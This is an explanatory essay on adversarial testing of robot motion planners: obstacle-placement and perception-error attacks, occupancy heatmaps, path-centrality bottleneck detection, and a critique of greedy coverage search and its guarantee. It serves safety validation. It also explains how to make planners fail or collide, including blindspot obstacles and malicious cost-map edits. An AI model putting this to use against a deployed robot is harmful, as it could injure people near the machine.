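# Adversarial testing of robot planning: finding fragile regions and measuring loss of robustness

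## What does a robot planner do, and what is an adversarial test of one?

A robot planner is a program that turns a goal, such as grasping a cup, into a motion that achieves it without hitting anything. Adversarial testing of a planner means searching for small, bounded changes to the scene or to the planner's input that make the planner fail. Security researchers do this to learn what an attacker could do to a robot, and safety engineers use similar searches to learn where a planner is weak when nobody is attacking it.

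A robot planner might have to move an arm with seven joints to reach a cup on a cluttered table. *Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (Orthey, Chamzas and Kavraki, 2023) includes a similar problem among its 24 benchmarks: the arm starts under the table and must reach a cylindrical object among the clutter on top. The workspace is the physical three-dimensional space that holds the arm, the table and the cup. A configuration is one setting of all seven joints, and the set of all settings is the seven-dimensional configuration space. Planners usually work in configuration space because a single point there fixes the position of the whole arm, including the elbow, which the position of the hand alone does not do.

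The clutter, though, is in the workspace. A bowl next to the cup rules out some joint settings, and with seven joints it is impractical to describe them all. Planners instead use a collision checker, which takes one configuration, computes where each link would be, and checks whether any link overlaps an object or another link. A feasible plan is a continuous path from the start configuration to one that meets the goal, where every configuration on the path passes the check.

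What counts as meeting the goal needs some care. A hand can take a cup from many sides and at several heights, so Tang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Occluding the Solution Space*, specify the goal as a region G, the set of all end-effector poses (positions and orientations of the hand) that count as success. The configurations that satisfy the goal are

Q_G = { q : FK(q) ∈ G },

where q is a configuration and FK, short for forward kinematics, is the function that gives the pose of the hand for each setting of the joints. A path that ends anywhere in Q_G is a success. This set is usually large. Six numbers fix a pose and the arm has seven joints, so even one exact pose typically leaves the elbow free to swing. A tester who demands one exact pose will therefore record failures in scenes where the arm could have taken the cup from two centimetres further left.

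### How planners produce motion, and how they fail

A sampling-based planner builds its path from random configurations. RRT, the rapidly-exploring random tree, starts a tree at the arm's current configuration. It repeatedly draws a random configuration, finds the nearest node in the tree, takes a short step from that node towards the draw, and keeps the step if it is collision-free. PRM, the probabilistic roadmap, scatters many collision-free configurations, joins each to its nearest neighbours where the connecting segment is also collision-free, and searches the resulting graph for a route. Many planners of this type are probabilistically complete, which means that if a path exists, the probability of finding it approaches 1 as the running time goes to infinity. On a real robot they have only a few seconds, so the typical failure is a timeout. A timeout can happen because the only route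 goes through a narrow passage, a part of configuration space so small that random draws rarely land in it. It can also happen because no path exists, since the basic algorithm keeps drawing until time runs out. The output is the same in both cases. Narrow passages are hard even with longer time limits. When Orthey and colleagues ran planners for up to 300 seconds on six such problems, the best ones came close to 100% success on only three.

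An optimisation-based planner starts with a complete but rough trajectory and changes it step by step to lower a cost. In *Adversarial Attacks on Optimization based Planners*, Vemprala and Kapoor (2020) write this cost as w_d·J_d(x) + w_c·J_c(x, a), where x is the trajectory, a holds the obstacle positions, and the weights w_d and w_c balance the two terms. J_d penalises undesirable motion, such as jerkiness, and J_c penalises collisions. The planner follows the cost's gradient downhill, which is fast and can push a colliding trajectory clear of an object. It can also end in a local minimum, where the trajectory still hits something and no small change improves it, even though a good path exists on the other side of the obstacle. Vemprala and Kapoor show that a single obstacle can make the planner fail. In a flat, two-dimensional problem, they placed one obstacle in each cell of a grid in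 turn. For some cells, the planner failed because the gradient gave no clear direction. For others, it succeeded only after many iterations, which is nearly equivalent to failure when a robot has a deadline.

A vision-language-action policy has no separate planning step of this kind. *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* describes such models as end-to-end learned systems that integrate visual and linguistic inputs. The policy takes in camera images and an instruction, outputs robot actions, and repeats the cycle as the scene changes. It typically fails by making contact with an obstacle, whereas a classical planner usually reports failure before the robot moves. When Tang and colleagues added boxes to scenes controlled by two such policies, OpenVLA and π0.5, the arm often slowed down near a box, drifted into it, and then oscillated or locked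 up. This is a qualitative observation, and they do not count how many runs went through each stage.

### The four parts of a test

An adversarial test needs a perturbation set, a budget, a failure criterion and a search. Tang and colleagues' experiments on a simulated seven-joint Franka arm in tabletop scenes illustrate all four.

The perturbation set contains every change the tester allows. Here, the changes are boxes with 5 cm edges. Their centres must lie within 30 cm of a corridor from the arm's start configuration to the goal region, and at least 10 cm from both the start configuration and the goal region, so that a tester can't succeed by walling in the cup. The budget limits the tester to one, three or five boxes.

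The failure criterion defines what counts as a failure, and in this case the stated definition differs from the one used in the experiments. By the stated definition, the attack succeeds if no feasible plan exists in the changed scene. In the experiments, a run fails if the planner returns nothing in a single five-second attempt, which is a much easier condition to meet.

The search is the procedure that picks a perturbation from the set. Tang and colleagues choose box positions from an occupancy heatmap, a grid over the workspace that scores each cell by how often the robot's body fills it across valid configurations. They never run the planner under test while choosing. The main alternative, planner-in-the-loop search, runs the planner on each candidate and keeps whichever degrades its performance most.

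Changing any one of these four parts can change the verdict on the same planner, so calling a planner robust means little unless the tester names all four. Szvoren, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Adversarial Obstacle Attacks in Search-based Path Planning for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, tested A*, an algorithm that finds shortest paths on a grid, by adding one obstacle to a mobile robot's map. Their criterion was delay, and they kept the obstacle small enough to leave some route open. Under the criterion "no path found", the same attack would have found no failures.

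### Changes to the scene and errors in perception

The boxes in the tabletop tests are physically present, so a planner that takes them into account is working correctly. Testers can also alter the object that the robot has to handle. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) searched for object shapes that make manipulation fail, and confirmed that the failures found in simulation carried over to a real arm.

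Other tests leave the scene alone and corrupt what the planner receives. Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, did this for simulated driving. Their perturbations shift or rotate a detected vehicle in the planner's input, or delete it for a while. The budget takes an unusual form. Instead of fixing a limit in advance, they look for the highest perception score α at which the car still breaks a driving rule:

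maximise α such that some drive with perception quality above α violates the rule.

In tests of two planners across five urban and highway scenarios, some inputs scored very highly on standard perception metrics and still led to planning failures. A perception module can therefore pass its own tests and still leave out information the planner needs.

The distinction affects how to interpret a failure. If the box is really on the table, "no plan found" may be the correct answer. If the detector has lost an oncoming car, the planner can compute a valid plan for a road without that car, and the failure appears later as a collision. The repair also belongs in a different part of the system. More planning time may help in the first case but will not help in the second.

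Some attacks fall between changing the scene and changing what the robot perceives. The obstacle in Szvoren and colleagues' test looks like a change to the scene, but it exists only in the robot's cost map, where malicious software has written it. Szvoren and colleagues also describe two attacks from a 2024 paper by Wu, Pierazzi, Du and Brandão, *Characterizing Physical Adversarial Attacks on Robot Motion Planners*. A planner-failure attack makes subtle physical changes after which the planner finds no valid path. A blindspot attack also changes only the scene, but it works through perception. It exploits occlusions and the sensors' limited field of view, so that the planner returns a path that is collision-free on its map but runs into something the robot never perceived. By the same account, small modifications raised failure rates to as much as 95% and collision rates to as much as 90%.

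### What the search is for

Falsification is the search for any failure. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines it as finding a disturbance x such that the resulting behaviour f(x) violates a stated safety property. One bad cell in Vemprala and Kapoor's grid is enough. Falsification scales to large systems because it does not try to cover every case, but for the same reason it generally cannot prove that no failures exist (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, *Adaptive Stress Testing*, 2018). It also tends to settle on a single failure and leave the rest of the space unexplored, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024).

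A tester may instead want the worst failure that the budget allows. With a budget of one obstacle, Szvoren and colleagues ran A* on the clean map, put the obstacle at each step of the resulting path in turn, ran A* again each time, and kept the position that gave the longest new path. In a simulated warehouse with 23 destinations, this delayed the robot by an average of 17.8 seconds, or 36%. Searching only the original path misses little here, since an obstacle that does not touch the path leaves it open. With two obstacles it could miss a good deal more, because the best place for the second may well be on the detour.

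Estimating how often failures occur is a different task, because it requires a probability distribution over the perturbations. The failure probability is the expected share of failures when x is drawn from that distribution. The random baseline of Tang and colleagues gives a rough example. With one box placed uniformly at random in the permitted region, RRT found a plan in 88.0% of 500 runs in their first scene, a failure rate of 12%. With the one box that their search selected, it found a plan in 79.6%, a failure rate of 20.4%. The 12% estimates how often RRT fails under uniform placement, which is surely not how objects are arranged on a kitchen table, and it includes any runs that would have failed with no box present. The 20.4% is closer to a worst case, so it is not an estimate of how often a robot will fail at work.

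Corso and colleagues list a somewhat different set of three tasks: finding a failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. The second replaces the security researcher's search for the worst failure, and adaptive stress testing does it with reinforcement learning. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues for estimating the probability directly, because a tester who has mapped the distribution of failures already has individual failures and can identify the most likely one.

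### From image classifiers and software to planners

The idea of adversarial testing comes from computer vision. Researchers showed that changes to an image too slight for a person to notice could make a neural network misclassify it, and later that patches and altered road signs could cause similar errors in the physical world. Early attacks on robots also targeted their vision. *Safety in Embodied AI*, a survey by Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), dates an attack on the iCub robot's object classifier to 2017. When Vemprala and Kapoor turned to planners in 2020, they noted that most adversarial work on autonomous systems still concerned perception.

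Sadeghi and colleagues' search borrows most directly from computer vision. It adapts the Boundary Attack, a method for fooling image classifiers whose internals the attacker cannot see. The search begins by deleting all detections of one road user and keeps the cases that cause a collision. It then uses bisection to find the shortest deletion that still causes a crash. From there it takes small random steps, restoring some of the missing detections with slight errors of position and angle, and accepts a step only if the perception score rises and the car still crashes. This produces an error close to the boundary between those that cause a crash and those that don't.

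The testing half has more in common with software fuzzing, in which engineers feed a program large numbers of generated inputs until one makes it crash. Falsification does this to a simulated machine, usually guiding the search with a score that measures how close it has come to a violation. In an early application, Lee and colleagues searched prototypes of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, for likely near misses and reported the results to its developers. The idea of denial of service, an attack that ties up a system without breaking into it, comes from computer security. Vemprala and Kapoor compared it to forcing a planner to iterate endlessly, and *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) applied the term to attacks that exploit a driving planner's excessive caution to make it fail its mission.

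### Attacks as a diagnostic tool

In most of this work, the end product is a scene in which the planner fails. In July 2026 Tang and colleagues suggested that their method can also "expose where feasibility concentrates and how quickly it collapses under bounded perturbations", and so guide improvements in robustness. For the arm and the cup, that would mean mapping the space above the table through which most feasible plans carry the forearm, and counting how many boxes it takes to block it. Their attack results make the suggestion worth examining, because five boxes reduced planning success to zero for three sampling-based planners in all three scenes with published figures. But they give the suggestion only one sentence in their closing discussion. Their experiments measure how well the attack works, and don't test whether a planner improves after being repaired with such a map.

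An attack can serve as a diagnosis only if several conditions hold. The heatmap scores single configurations, but a plan is a connected sequence of them, so the busiest cells may not be the ones that plans depend on. How quickly performance collapses may depend as much on the search that placed the boxes as on the planner. A success rate of zero after five seconds could mean that the planner failed or that the boxes left no path to find. A failing arrangement might belong to a broad fragile region, or the planner might succeed once one box moves by a centimetre. A planner repaired to handle these boxes may do no better against the next set.

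## How can one map where feasible plans concentrate in the workspace?

Tang and colleagues use their occupancy heatmap to map where an arm's plans concentrate, which doesn't require a planner. A tester could also run a planner many times and record which parts of the workspace the arm passes through. The meaning of a high heatmap score depends on the details of how the heatmap is built.

### Building the occupancy heatmap

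Tang and colleagues first divide the workspace into cubic cells with 2 cm edges. They leave out the cells that the table and other fixed objects fill, and set the score of every remaining cell to zero. Then they sample configurations, discard any in which the arm hits itself or the scene, and keep 15,000 valid ones. Each valid configuration q gets a weight

w(q) = s_man(q)^γ₁ · s_clr(q)^γ₂.

They set both exponents to 1, so the weight is the product of the two scores.

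The first score measures manipulability, which is roughly how freely the hand can move in every direction from q. It uses the Yoshikawa index m(q):

m(q) = √det( J(q) J(q)ᵀ ),  s_man(q) = m(q) / ( m(q) + κ ), with κ = 0.01.

The Jacobian J(q) is the matrix that converts joint speeds into the linear and angular velocity of the hand. At a singularity, such as when the arm is stretched out straight, the hand can no longer move in at least one direction, and m(q) falls to zero. The fraction keeps the score below 1. Roboticists have long used this index to judge single postures. According to *RichMap* (2026), later work extended it to joint limits and collisions, but the extended versions are still local measures of quality.

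The second score measures clearance:

s_clr(q) = min( d_clr(q) / d_safe, 1 ),

where d_clr(q) is the distance from the arm's body to the nearest fixed obstacle. With d_safe at 10 cm, the value Tang and colleagues give, an arm that comes within 5 cm of a bowl scores 0.5, and an arm at least 10 cm from everything scores 1. (An arm's base touches whatever it stands on, so an implementation has to leave the base or its support out of the distance. Otherwise every configuration would score 0.)

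The last step adds w(q) to every free cell that the arm's body fills at q. Three example configurations show how the weights differ. In q₁, the arm is in open space with m = 0.09 and 15 cm of clearance, so its weight is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. In q₂, it has m = 0.04 and passes 5 cm from a bowl, so its weight is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. In q₃, it is close to a singularity, with m = 0.01 and 2 cm of clearance, so its weight is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

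| Cell | Configurations that fill it | Count | Heatmap score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the base | q₁, q₂, q₃ | 3 | 1.4 |
| Just above the table | q₁, q₂ | 2 | 1.3 |
| High above the table | q₁ | 1 | 0.9 |
| Between the bowl and the cup | q₂, q₃ | 2 | 0.5 |

The cell between the bowl and the cup contains twice as many configurations as the cell high above the table, but its score is only slightly more than half as high.

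### What a high score means

Tang and colleagues call the high-scoring regions "spatial bottlenecks" and write that the heatmap encodes "the density of robust trajectories", but it is computed only from single configurations and doesn't account for whether the arm can move from one to another. It also leaves out the start and the goal, so a cell behind the robot can score as high as one on the way to the cup.

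The cells with the highest scores may be the least informative. The first link of an arm like the Franka turns about a vertical axis, so it fills almost the same cells in all 15,000 configurations. Those cells get nearly the full sum of the weights because the arm is mounted there. This should have little effect on the attack, which excludes positions within 10 cm of the start configuration, but it matters more when the map is used for diagnosis. For that use, it would be better to leave out the inner links or compare each cell's score with its score in an empty scene.

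Tang and colleagues' argument for the weights, that planners favour configurations with high manipulability and clearance, is also weaker than it looks. The basic RRT algorithm keeps any collision-free step, and PRM*, a version of PRM that converges on the shortest path, may pass close to obstacles to shorten the path. Both planners sample open regions more often because these take up more of the configuration space, but an unweighted count of uniform samples would already reflect that.

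Clearance probably has a larger effect than manipulability. In the published results for the three sampling-based planners, the lowest manipulability along a successful path averages between about 0.036 and 0.069, depending on the scene and the attack. With κ = 0.01, these values give scores of 0.78 to 0.87, so only configurations close to a singularity lose much weight. Penalising those configurations has some use if the joint values are sampled uniformly. Dupoiron, Michaud and Roberge (2026) recall in *HERON* that large joint movements near a singularity produce only small movements of the hand, so uniform joint samples bias a workspace map towards singular configurations.

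Sample size limits what the map can show. Fifteen thousand configurations of a seven-joint arm are fewer than a grid with four values per joint would contain (4⁷ = 16,384). *Sim4RAD* (2026), a toolkit for designing robot arms, uses tens of millions of configurations to map where the end of an arm can reach. The two counts are not fully comparable, because each configuration there marks one point, while each configuration in the heatmap marks every cell inside the arm. A cell that 1% of configurations fill receives about 150 contributions, which is enough for a fairly stable score, but a cell that one configuration in 10,000 fills receives only one or two.

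### Two chambers and a gap

Roboticists usually mean something different by "bottleneck". *Passage-traversing optimal path planning with sampling-based algorithms* (2025) notes that passages have no agreed definition, but people generally understand them as passable regions of configuration space whose removal changes how the space is connected. Such a region can contain very few samples.

For example, a point robot on a flat floor might move between two chambers, each 1 m by 1 m, through a gap 10 cm wide in a wall 10 cm thick. With 2 cm cells, each chamber has 2,500 cells and the gap has 25. If 15,000 samples fall uniformly over the free floor, each cell gets about three, including those in the gap. The clearance weight then lowers the scores of cells near walls. Cells in the open part of a chamber keep their score of 3. In the gap, the robot is never more than 5 cm from a wall, so scores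 range from about 1.5 in the middle to 0.3 at the sides, averaging roughly 0.8. Every plan from one chamber to the other has to cross the gap, yet its cells score about as low as those along the chamber walls, which no plan needs to use.

Suppose an attacker has one plug, 10 cm by 10 cm. In the gap, it covers cells with a total score of about 19 and blocks every plan between the chambers. In the middle of a chamber, it covers a total of about 75 but blocks none of them, because the robot can go round it. A search that follows the heatmap would put the plug in the chamber. A heatmap recomputed after the gap is sealed also looks almost the same as before. It is missing 25 cells, but both chambers still have high scores, so a tester could not tell from it that the number of feasible plans had fallen to zero.

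In three dimensions, random samples land in a gap even less often. *GNN-DIP* (2026) includes test scenes in a unit cube where every path must cross walls that each have a single door, 0.035 to 0.05 wide. It gives the chance that a random sample lands in a door of width ε as ε³. At these widths, an average of 0.6 to 1.9 out of 15,000 samples would land in a given door.

The heatmap can work better for a real arm than for a point because the arm is a chain with a fixed base. When the hand is inside a shelf, another link has to fill part of the shelf's opening. Every sampled configuration with the hand inside therefore adds weight to the opening, which can then score well. The clearance weight still lowers that score, so if the forearm has 2 cm to spare, each of those configurations counts for at most a fifth. The heatmap may also miss bottlenecks that aren't openings the arm reaches through.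 For example, to get from one side of a post to the other, the arm may have to fold its elbow into a posture that random sampling rarely produces.

The attack results are mixed too. In the third scene, PRM* found a plan in 98.4% of runs with one randomly placed box, and in 71.2% with one box placed using the heatmap. Both methods chose from the same permitted region, so the drop came from where the heatmap method put the box within it. In the first scene, the same comparison gave 81.0% and 80.6%, a difference well within chance for 500 runs each. Tang and colleagues report no attack with an unweighted heatmap, so it is unclear whether the weights help.

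### Reachability maps, and whether a map carries over to a new scene

In Tang and colleagues' formulas, the scene's obstacles affect the validity check, the clearance score and the list of free cells. The formulas therefore do not support their claim that the heatmap depends on the robot's kinematics and not on the layout of the scene, so that one map per robot is enough. Testers could build the map in an empty scene and reuse it, but it would contain no gaps, because there would be no walls. Rebuilding it for each scene would take about 21 minutes each time, roughly as long as the main planner-in-the-loop attack in their comparison takes per task, so most of the time saving would disappear.

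A reachability map records how well a robot's hand can reach each part of the workspace. Zacharias, Borst and Hirzinger (2007) observed that an arm can reach some regions only from particular directions, and they called a map of this directional structure a capability map. Their short account of the method, *The Capability Map*, gives each cell a score of R/N, where N is the number of hand poses in a set that covers the possible directions and R is the number of those poses the arm can reach. A robot can then look up which of its arms should take a bottle and from which side. *Reachability and Dexterity*, by Porges, Lampariello and colleagues, uses "capability map" slightly differently, to mean a reachability map with an added measure of local dexterity.

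These maps cover the hand, whereas the heatmap also counts the forearm and elbow, which obstacles can also block. Many of the maps also leave out surrounding objects. *RAM* (2026) defines a pose as reachable if some setting of the joints attains it without self-collision, regardless of other objects. Dupoiron and colleagues point out that maps precomputed without obstacles become inaccurate near obstacles.

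Dupoiron and colleagues include obstacles in their maps, which cover a 2.56 m cube around a six-joint arm. With 2 cm cells and 50 hand poses per cell, each map has about 105 million poses before filtering and takes about 90 minutes to compute exactly. They trained a neural network on roughly 1,000 examples to predict a map from a depth camera's view, which takes 115 milliseconds. The full-precision version predicts 95% of cells to within one step of the exact score on a 51-level scale. A similar network might be able to predict an occupancy heatmap for each new scene, although they did not try this. Finding doorways this way would be harder because such networks tend to smooth sharp changes, so the hardest cells to predict are those where the score changes abruptly, including at the edges of obstacles.

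But even an exact reachability map with obstacles would miss the gap between the two chambers. Its score at each pose depends on whether a collision-free configuration exists there, not on whether the robot can get there from its start. If someone seals the gap, the far chamber keeps its high scores.

### Counting paths instead of configurations

The tester can find the gap by counting paths. Ichter, Schmerling and colleagues (2019), in *Learned Critical Probabilistic Roadmaps for Robotic Motion Planning*, do this with betweenness centrality, a measure from graph theory. They build a roadmap, compute shortest paths from randomly chosen nodes to all the others, and add one to a node's score each time a shortest path uses it. They don't count a path toward a node's score if the robot could skip that node by going straight from the one before it to the one after.

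Suppose a roadmap has 100 nodes in each chamber and one in the gap, which is the only connection between the chambers. Of the 19,900 pairs of chamber nodes, 10,000 lie on opposite sides of the wall, and every shortest path joining such a pair goes through the gap node. Paths within a chamber don't add to any node's score, because the robot can always travel in a straight line across an open square room. The gap node, which had a low value in the heatmap, therefore has the highest score here.

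Ichter and colleagues have some evidence that the scores identify useful states. In a two-dimensional test with narrow passages, they trained a neural network to predict the scores and used it to choose some of a roadmap's samples. With 20 samples in total, the roadmap connected a space that 1,000 uniform samples had left disconnected. *An Analysis of Constraint-Based Multi-Agent Pathfinding Algorithms* (2025) applies the same measure to grid maps, where it clearly separates open areas from narrow passages in a city map and a computer game map. In a uniform open space, the scores hardly vary. Rescaling them to a common range could make these small differences look like structure, so the tester should check the variance first.

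Centrality misses a gap when the roadmap has no connection through it, because no shortest path then crosses the gap and its score is zero. Ichter and colleagues saw this with an L-shaped robot, for which states near some narrow passages scored close to zero. The neural network reduces the problem because it predicts a state's score from its immediate surroundings, whether or not a particular roadmap connects through the gap. The scores depend on the scene and also on the local planner, which moves the robot between nodes. In an office building, a robot with a learned controller could often steer through doorways on its own, and the most critical states were not always at the doors.

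An arm requires one more step because a roadmap node is a setting of seven joints, not a place in the workspace. A tester could keep the last step of Tang and colleagues' construction but replace w(q) with the centrality of q, so that each cell collects the centrality of the configurations in which the arm fills it. Counting only paths from the start to the goal region would also tie the map to the task. Neither paper tries this, and Ichter and colleagues leave robot arms to future work. It would also take more computation because it needs a roadmap for every scene.

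A different way of counting paths starts from random obstacles. Erickson and LaValle proposed a criterion called survivability in 2009, which measures how likely it is that a single obstacle blocks many paths in a set. Lyu, Chen and Balkcom, in *k-survivability*, define a related probability directly: the chance that at least k of n robots, each committed to its own path, reach their goals when traps appear at random. If each trap i appears independently with probability p_i, a path P survives with probability

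Pr(P) = ∏ (1 − p_i), taken over all traps i that touch P.

For two paths, the chance that at least one survives is Pr(P₁) + Pr(P₂) − Pr(both survive).

Suppose each path passes five possible trap sites, and each trap appears independently with probability 0.1. One path survives with probability 0.59. With two paths that share no sites, at least one survives with probability 0.83. If both must pass through a gap where one trap would block them, that probability falls to 0.79. The difference grows as the tester adds paths that are otherwise separate, because the probability approaches 1 without a shared site but can't exceed 0.9 with the gap, which stays open with probability 0.9. The tester can find the gap by looking for a trap site that lies on every path in the set.

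This calculation is only as reliable as its set of paths. If they all go through one door because the planner found it first, that door will appear indispensable even when another is open. Centrality has a similar weakness. If the wall has a second gap at its far end, and the start and goal are both near the first, all the shortest paths between them use the first gap, even though closing it would only force the robot to take a detour. The path-set calculation also assumes that robots cannot change course. *Path Diversity Is Only Part of the Problem* (Knepper and Mason, 2009) showed that a set of paths that does well in a single check against random obstacles is not necessarily good for a robot that replans as it moves.

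### Looking for passages in the shape of the free space

Some recent work looks for the passage directly. *Topological Necessities* (2026) measures how much free space lies at each distance ρ from the goal region:

μ(ρ) = H^(d−1)(S_ρ),

where S_ρ is the set of free points at distance ρ, d is the dimension of the space, and H^(d−1) is the size of that set, which is a length in the plane and an area in three dimensions. With the goal deep in the right-hand chamber, μ is of the order of a metre inside the chamber, drops to about 10 cm at the gap and rises again on the other side. The doorway appears as a valley. Random sampling also produces valleys by chance, but these are shallow, so the method keeps only those deeper than a threshold. A side room at the same distance from the goal as the gap would add to μ and make the true valley shallower.

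The planner in *GNN-DIP* divides the free space into cells whose shared boundaries capture every door exactly, so finding a door does not depend on chance. It succeeded in every run on all four types of scene with narrow doors, while AIT*, a sampling-based planner, failed in every run on two of those types. However, these scenes are three-dimensional, and dividing a seven-dimensional configuration space exactly is far harder.

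*TAPOM* (2025), a planner for manipulating long objects in clutter, looks for potential passages in the workspace. It splits the obstacles into pieces, links the pieces that touch, and treats each closed ring of pieces as a potential passage. A door frame forms such a ring, but so does a mug handle, which is not a useful passage for the arm. The planner therefore has to associate passages with collision-free robot configurations before it can use them.

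*A Novel Narrow Region Detector for Sampling-Based Planners' Efficiency* (2025) cites earlier work that rates detecting narrow passages as harder than motion planning itself. If that is right, a map built with little compute and no planner will probably miss some doorways. The tester can check a suspected doorway by blocking it and rerunning the planner, as Vemprala and Kapoor did for every cell of their grid.

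## How does a search choose the obstacles that do the most damage?

Vemprala and Kapoor could try an obstacle in every cell of their grid because the problem was two-dimensional and they placed only one obstacle at a time. An arm works in three dimensions, and a cubic metre of 2 cm cells has 50 × 50 × 50 = 125,000 positions for the centre of one box. If a planner run takes half a second, roughly the average for RRT in the tests by Tang and colleagues, trying each position once takes about 17 hours. But a single run is weak evidence about a planner that samples at random, and Tang and colleagues used 500 runs to measure each success rate. With 500 runs per position, the search would take about a year.

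With three boxes, the number of arrangements is

125,000 × 124,999 × 124,998 / 6 ≈ 3.3 × 10¹⁴,

where the division by 6 is there because the boxes are identical and their order doesn't matter. At half a second each, one run per arrangement would take about five million years. Leaving the planner out is not enough to fix this. A computer that scored a million arrangements per second by some simpler rule would still need ten years.

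A real test usually permits fewer positions. If the corridor in the tabletop tests, which has a 30 cm radius, is 60 cm long, it contains about 21,000 cells. At a million arrangements per second, checking every arrangement of three boxes would then take 18 days, and five boxes would take over a million years. A search therefore has to skip almost every arrangement, and it may miss the worst one.

### Greedy coverage

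Tang and colleagues replace the question "which boxes stop the planner?" with one that a computer can answer quickly: which boxes cover the most heat? Heat here means the score of a cell in the occupancy heatmap. With a budget of M boxes, the search tries to

maximise Σ H(v), summed over every cell v that at least one box fills,

where H(v) is the heat of cell v. A cell counts once, however many boxes fill it.

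The search begins by listing candidate positions for the centre of a box. These are the free cells that have some heat, lie inside the corridor between the start position and the goal region, and are more than 10 cm from both the start configuration and the goal region. The corners of a 5 cm box are 4.3 cm from its centre, so the arm always starts at least 5.7 cm from any box the search adds. If the corridor follows the hand's direct route, parts of the elbow's route may lie outside it, and the search cannot put a box there, however much heat those cells have.

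For each candidate position, the search adds up the heat of the cells that a box there would fill, and it places the first box where the total is highest. It then recalculates each total without the heat that the first box already covers, which gives the position's marginal gain. The search removes every position within 5 cm of the chosen centre, places the next box where the marginal gain is highest, and repeats until it has placed the allowed number of boxes or run out of positions. A box centred on a cell covers about 27 cells, so with 21,000 candidates and five boxes the search takes fewer than three million additions.

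Tang and colleagues say that the 5 cm spacing rule forces the boxes to obstruct several trajectories instead of one. The rule is weak at these settings because the boxes are themselves 5 cm wide. On the 2 cm grid, two boxes in a row can have centres 6 cm apart, which leaves a 1 cm gap too narrow for any link of the arm. Three boxes can therefore still form a wall 17 cm long.

Greedy choice can miss the best arrangement even in a tiny problem. Suppose four cells in a row have heat 3, 4, 4 and 3, and a box can go in three positions:

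| Position | Cells covered | Heat covered |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | 7 |
| B | 3 and 4 | 7 |
| C | 2 and 3 | 8 |

With two boxes and no spacing rule, the greedy search takes C first because its total, 8, is the highest. Adding A or B then contributes only 3, because C already covers one of the cells in each, so the search finishes with 11. The best choice is A and B, which together cover all 14.

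### What the guarantee covers

Greedy choice always covers at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the heat that the best possible set of boxes would cover. Finding that best set is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. The 63% guarantee holds because, as Tang and colleagues point out, the objective is submodular. This means that it has diminishing returns, so the more heat the existing boxes cover, the less a new box can add.

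The proof is short. Call the best possible total H*, and call the gap between H* and the heat covered so far the shortfall. The M boxes of the best arrangement could, between them, make up the whole shortfall, so at least one of them would make up at least 1/M of it. The greedy search picks the position with the highest gain, so its next box does at least as well. Each step therefore leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/M of the previous shortfall, and after M steps

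shortfall ≤ (1 − 1/M)^M · H* ≤ H*/e.

For small budgets the guarantee is better than 63%, at 75% for two boxes and 67% for five. In the four-cell example, the guarantee is 75% of 14, or 10.5, and the greedy search covered 11.

The proof assumes that the boxes in the best arrangement are still available at every step, and the spacing rule breaks this assumption. Suppose the four cells are each 2.5 cm wide, so a box covering two cells is 5 cm wide, as in the tabletop tests. The centres of A and B are exactly 5 cm apart, which the rule allows, so the best total is still 14. But the centre of C is only 2.5 cm from each of theirs. Once the greedy search chooses C, the rule removes both A and B, and the search stops with one box and a total of 8. That is 57% of the best total, below both the 75% guarantee for two boxes and the general guarantee of 63%.

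Tang and colleagues state the guarantee without discussing the spacing rule, and cite a 1999 paper by Khuller, Moss and Naor on the budgeted maximum coverage problem. As the example shows, the guarantee does not hold for the algorithm they run. A much weaker guarantee holds because the first box covers at least as much as any single box in the best arrangement. The total for M boxes is therefore always at least 1/M of the best, or 20% for five boxes.

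The loss in practice is probably much smaller than that, because heat usually changes gradually from one cell to the next and there are many other good positions a few centimetres away. A tester can also bound the loss in a given scene. At any stage of the search, the best total cannot exceed the heat already covered plus the M highest marginal gains, including those of positions that the spacing rule has removed. In the example, this limit is 8 + 3 + 3 = 14 after C is in place, so the final total of 8 could be far from the best. The simplest fix is to drop the spacing rule, because marginal gain already discourages overlap by not counting cells that another box covers.

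The guarantee, where it holds, applies to how much heat the obstacles cover, not to whether they block plans. In the example of two chambers and a gap, even a search that found the placement covering the most heat would put the plug in the middle of a chamber, where it blocks nothing.

No similar guarantee is available for blocked plans themselves, because they don't have diminishing returns. If the gap is 10 cm wide and each box is 5 cm wide, one box leaves room for a point robot to pass, so it blocks no route between the chambers. The second box blocks all of them. A greedy search that counted blocked routes would score the first box at zero and have no basis for placing it. Heat coverage has the advantage of increasing when half a wall is built, but it increases by the same amount even if no later box completes the wall.

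### Running the planner inside the search

The alternative is to measure the damage directly by running a planner on each candidate scene. *Characterizing Physical Adversarial Attacks on Robot Motion Planners* (Wu, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2024) presented its planner-failure and blindspot attacks as the first physical attacks on motion planners. According to Tang and colleagues, the search behind the planner-failure attack repeatedly queries a planner, a version of RRT, to improve the positions of the obstacles. They also say that its goal is one exact pose. A search like this can use earlier results to choose candidates instead of trying them at random. Vemprala and Kapoor, for example, use Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next candidate.

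The blindspot attack, in which the robot hits something its sensors missed, needs a different score. For each candidate, the search must compute what the sensors would detect, plan a path on that incomplete map, and check the path against the full scene. This requires knowing where the sensors are and what blocks their view, which the heatmap does not record. For example, a box near a tall jug is a good candidate only if the jug blocks the camera's view of it.

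Heat might suit blindspot attacks better than planner-failure attacks. When the planner has detected a box, it tries to route the arm around it, so heat at the box's position does not show whether the box will stop the arm. In a blindspot attack the box is undetected and the planner does not try to avoid it, so a collision is more likely where the arm passes more often. A tester could limit the candidates to cells hidden from the camera and then maximise the heat covered, though neither group reports trying this.

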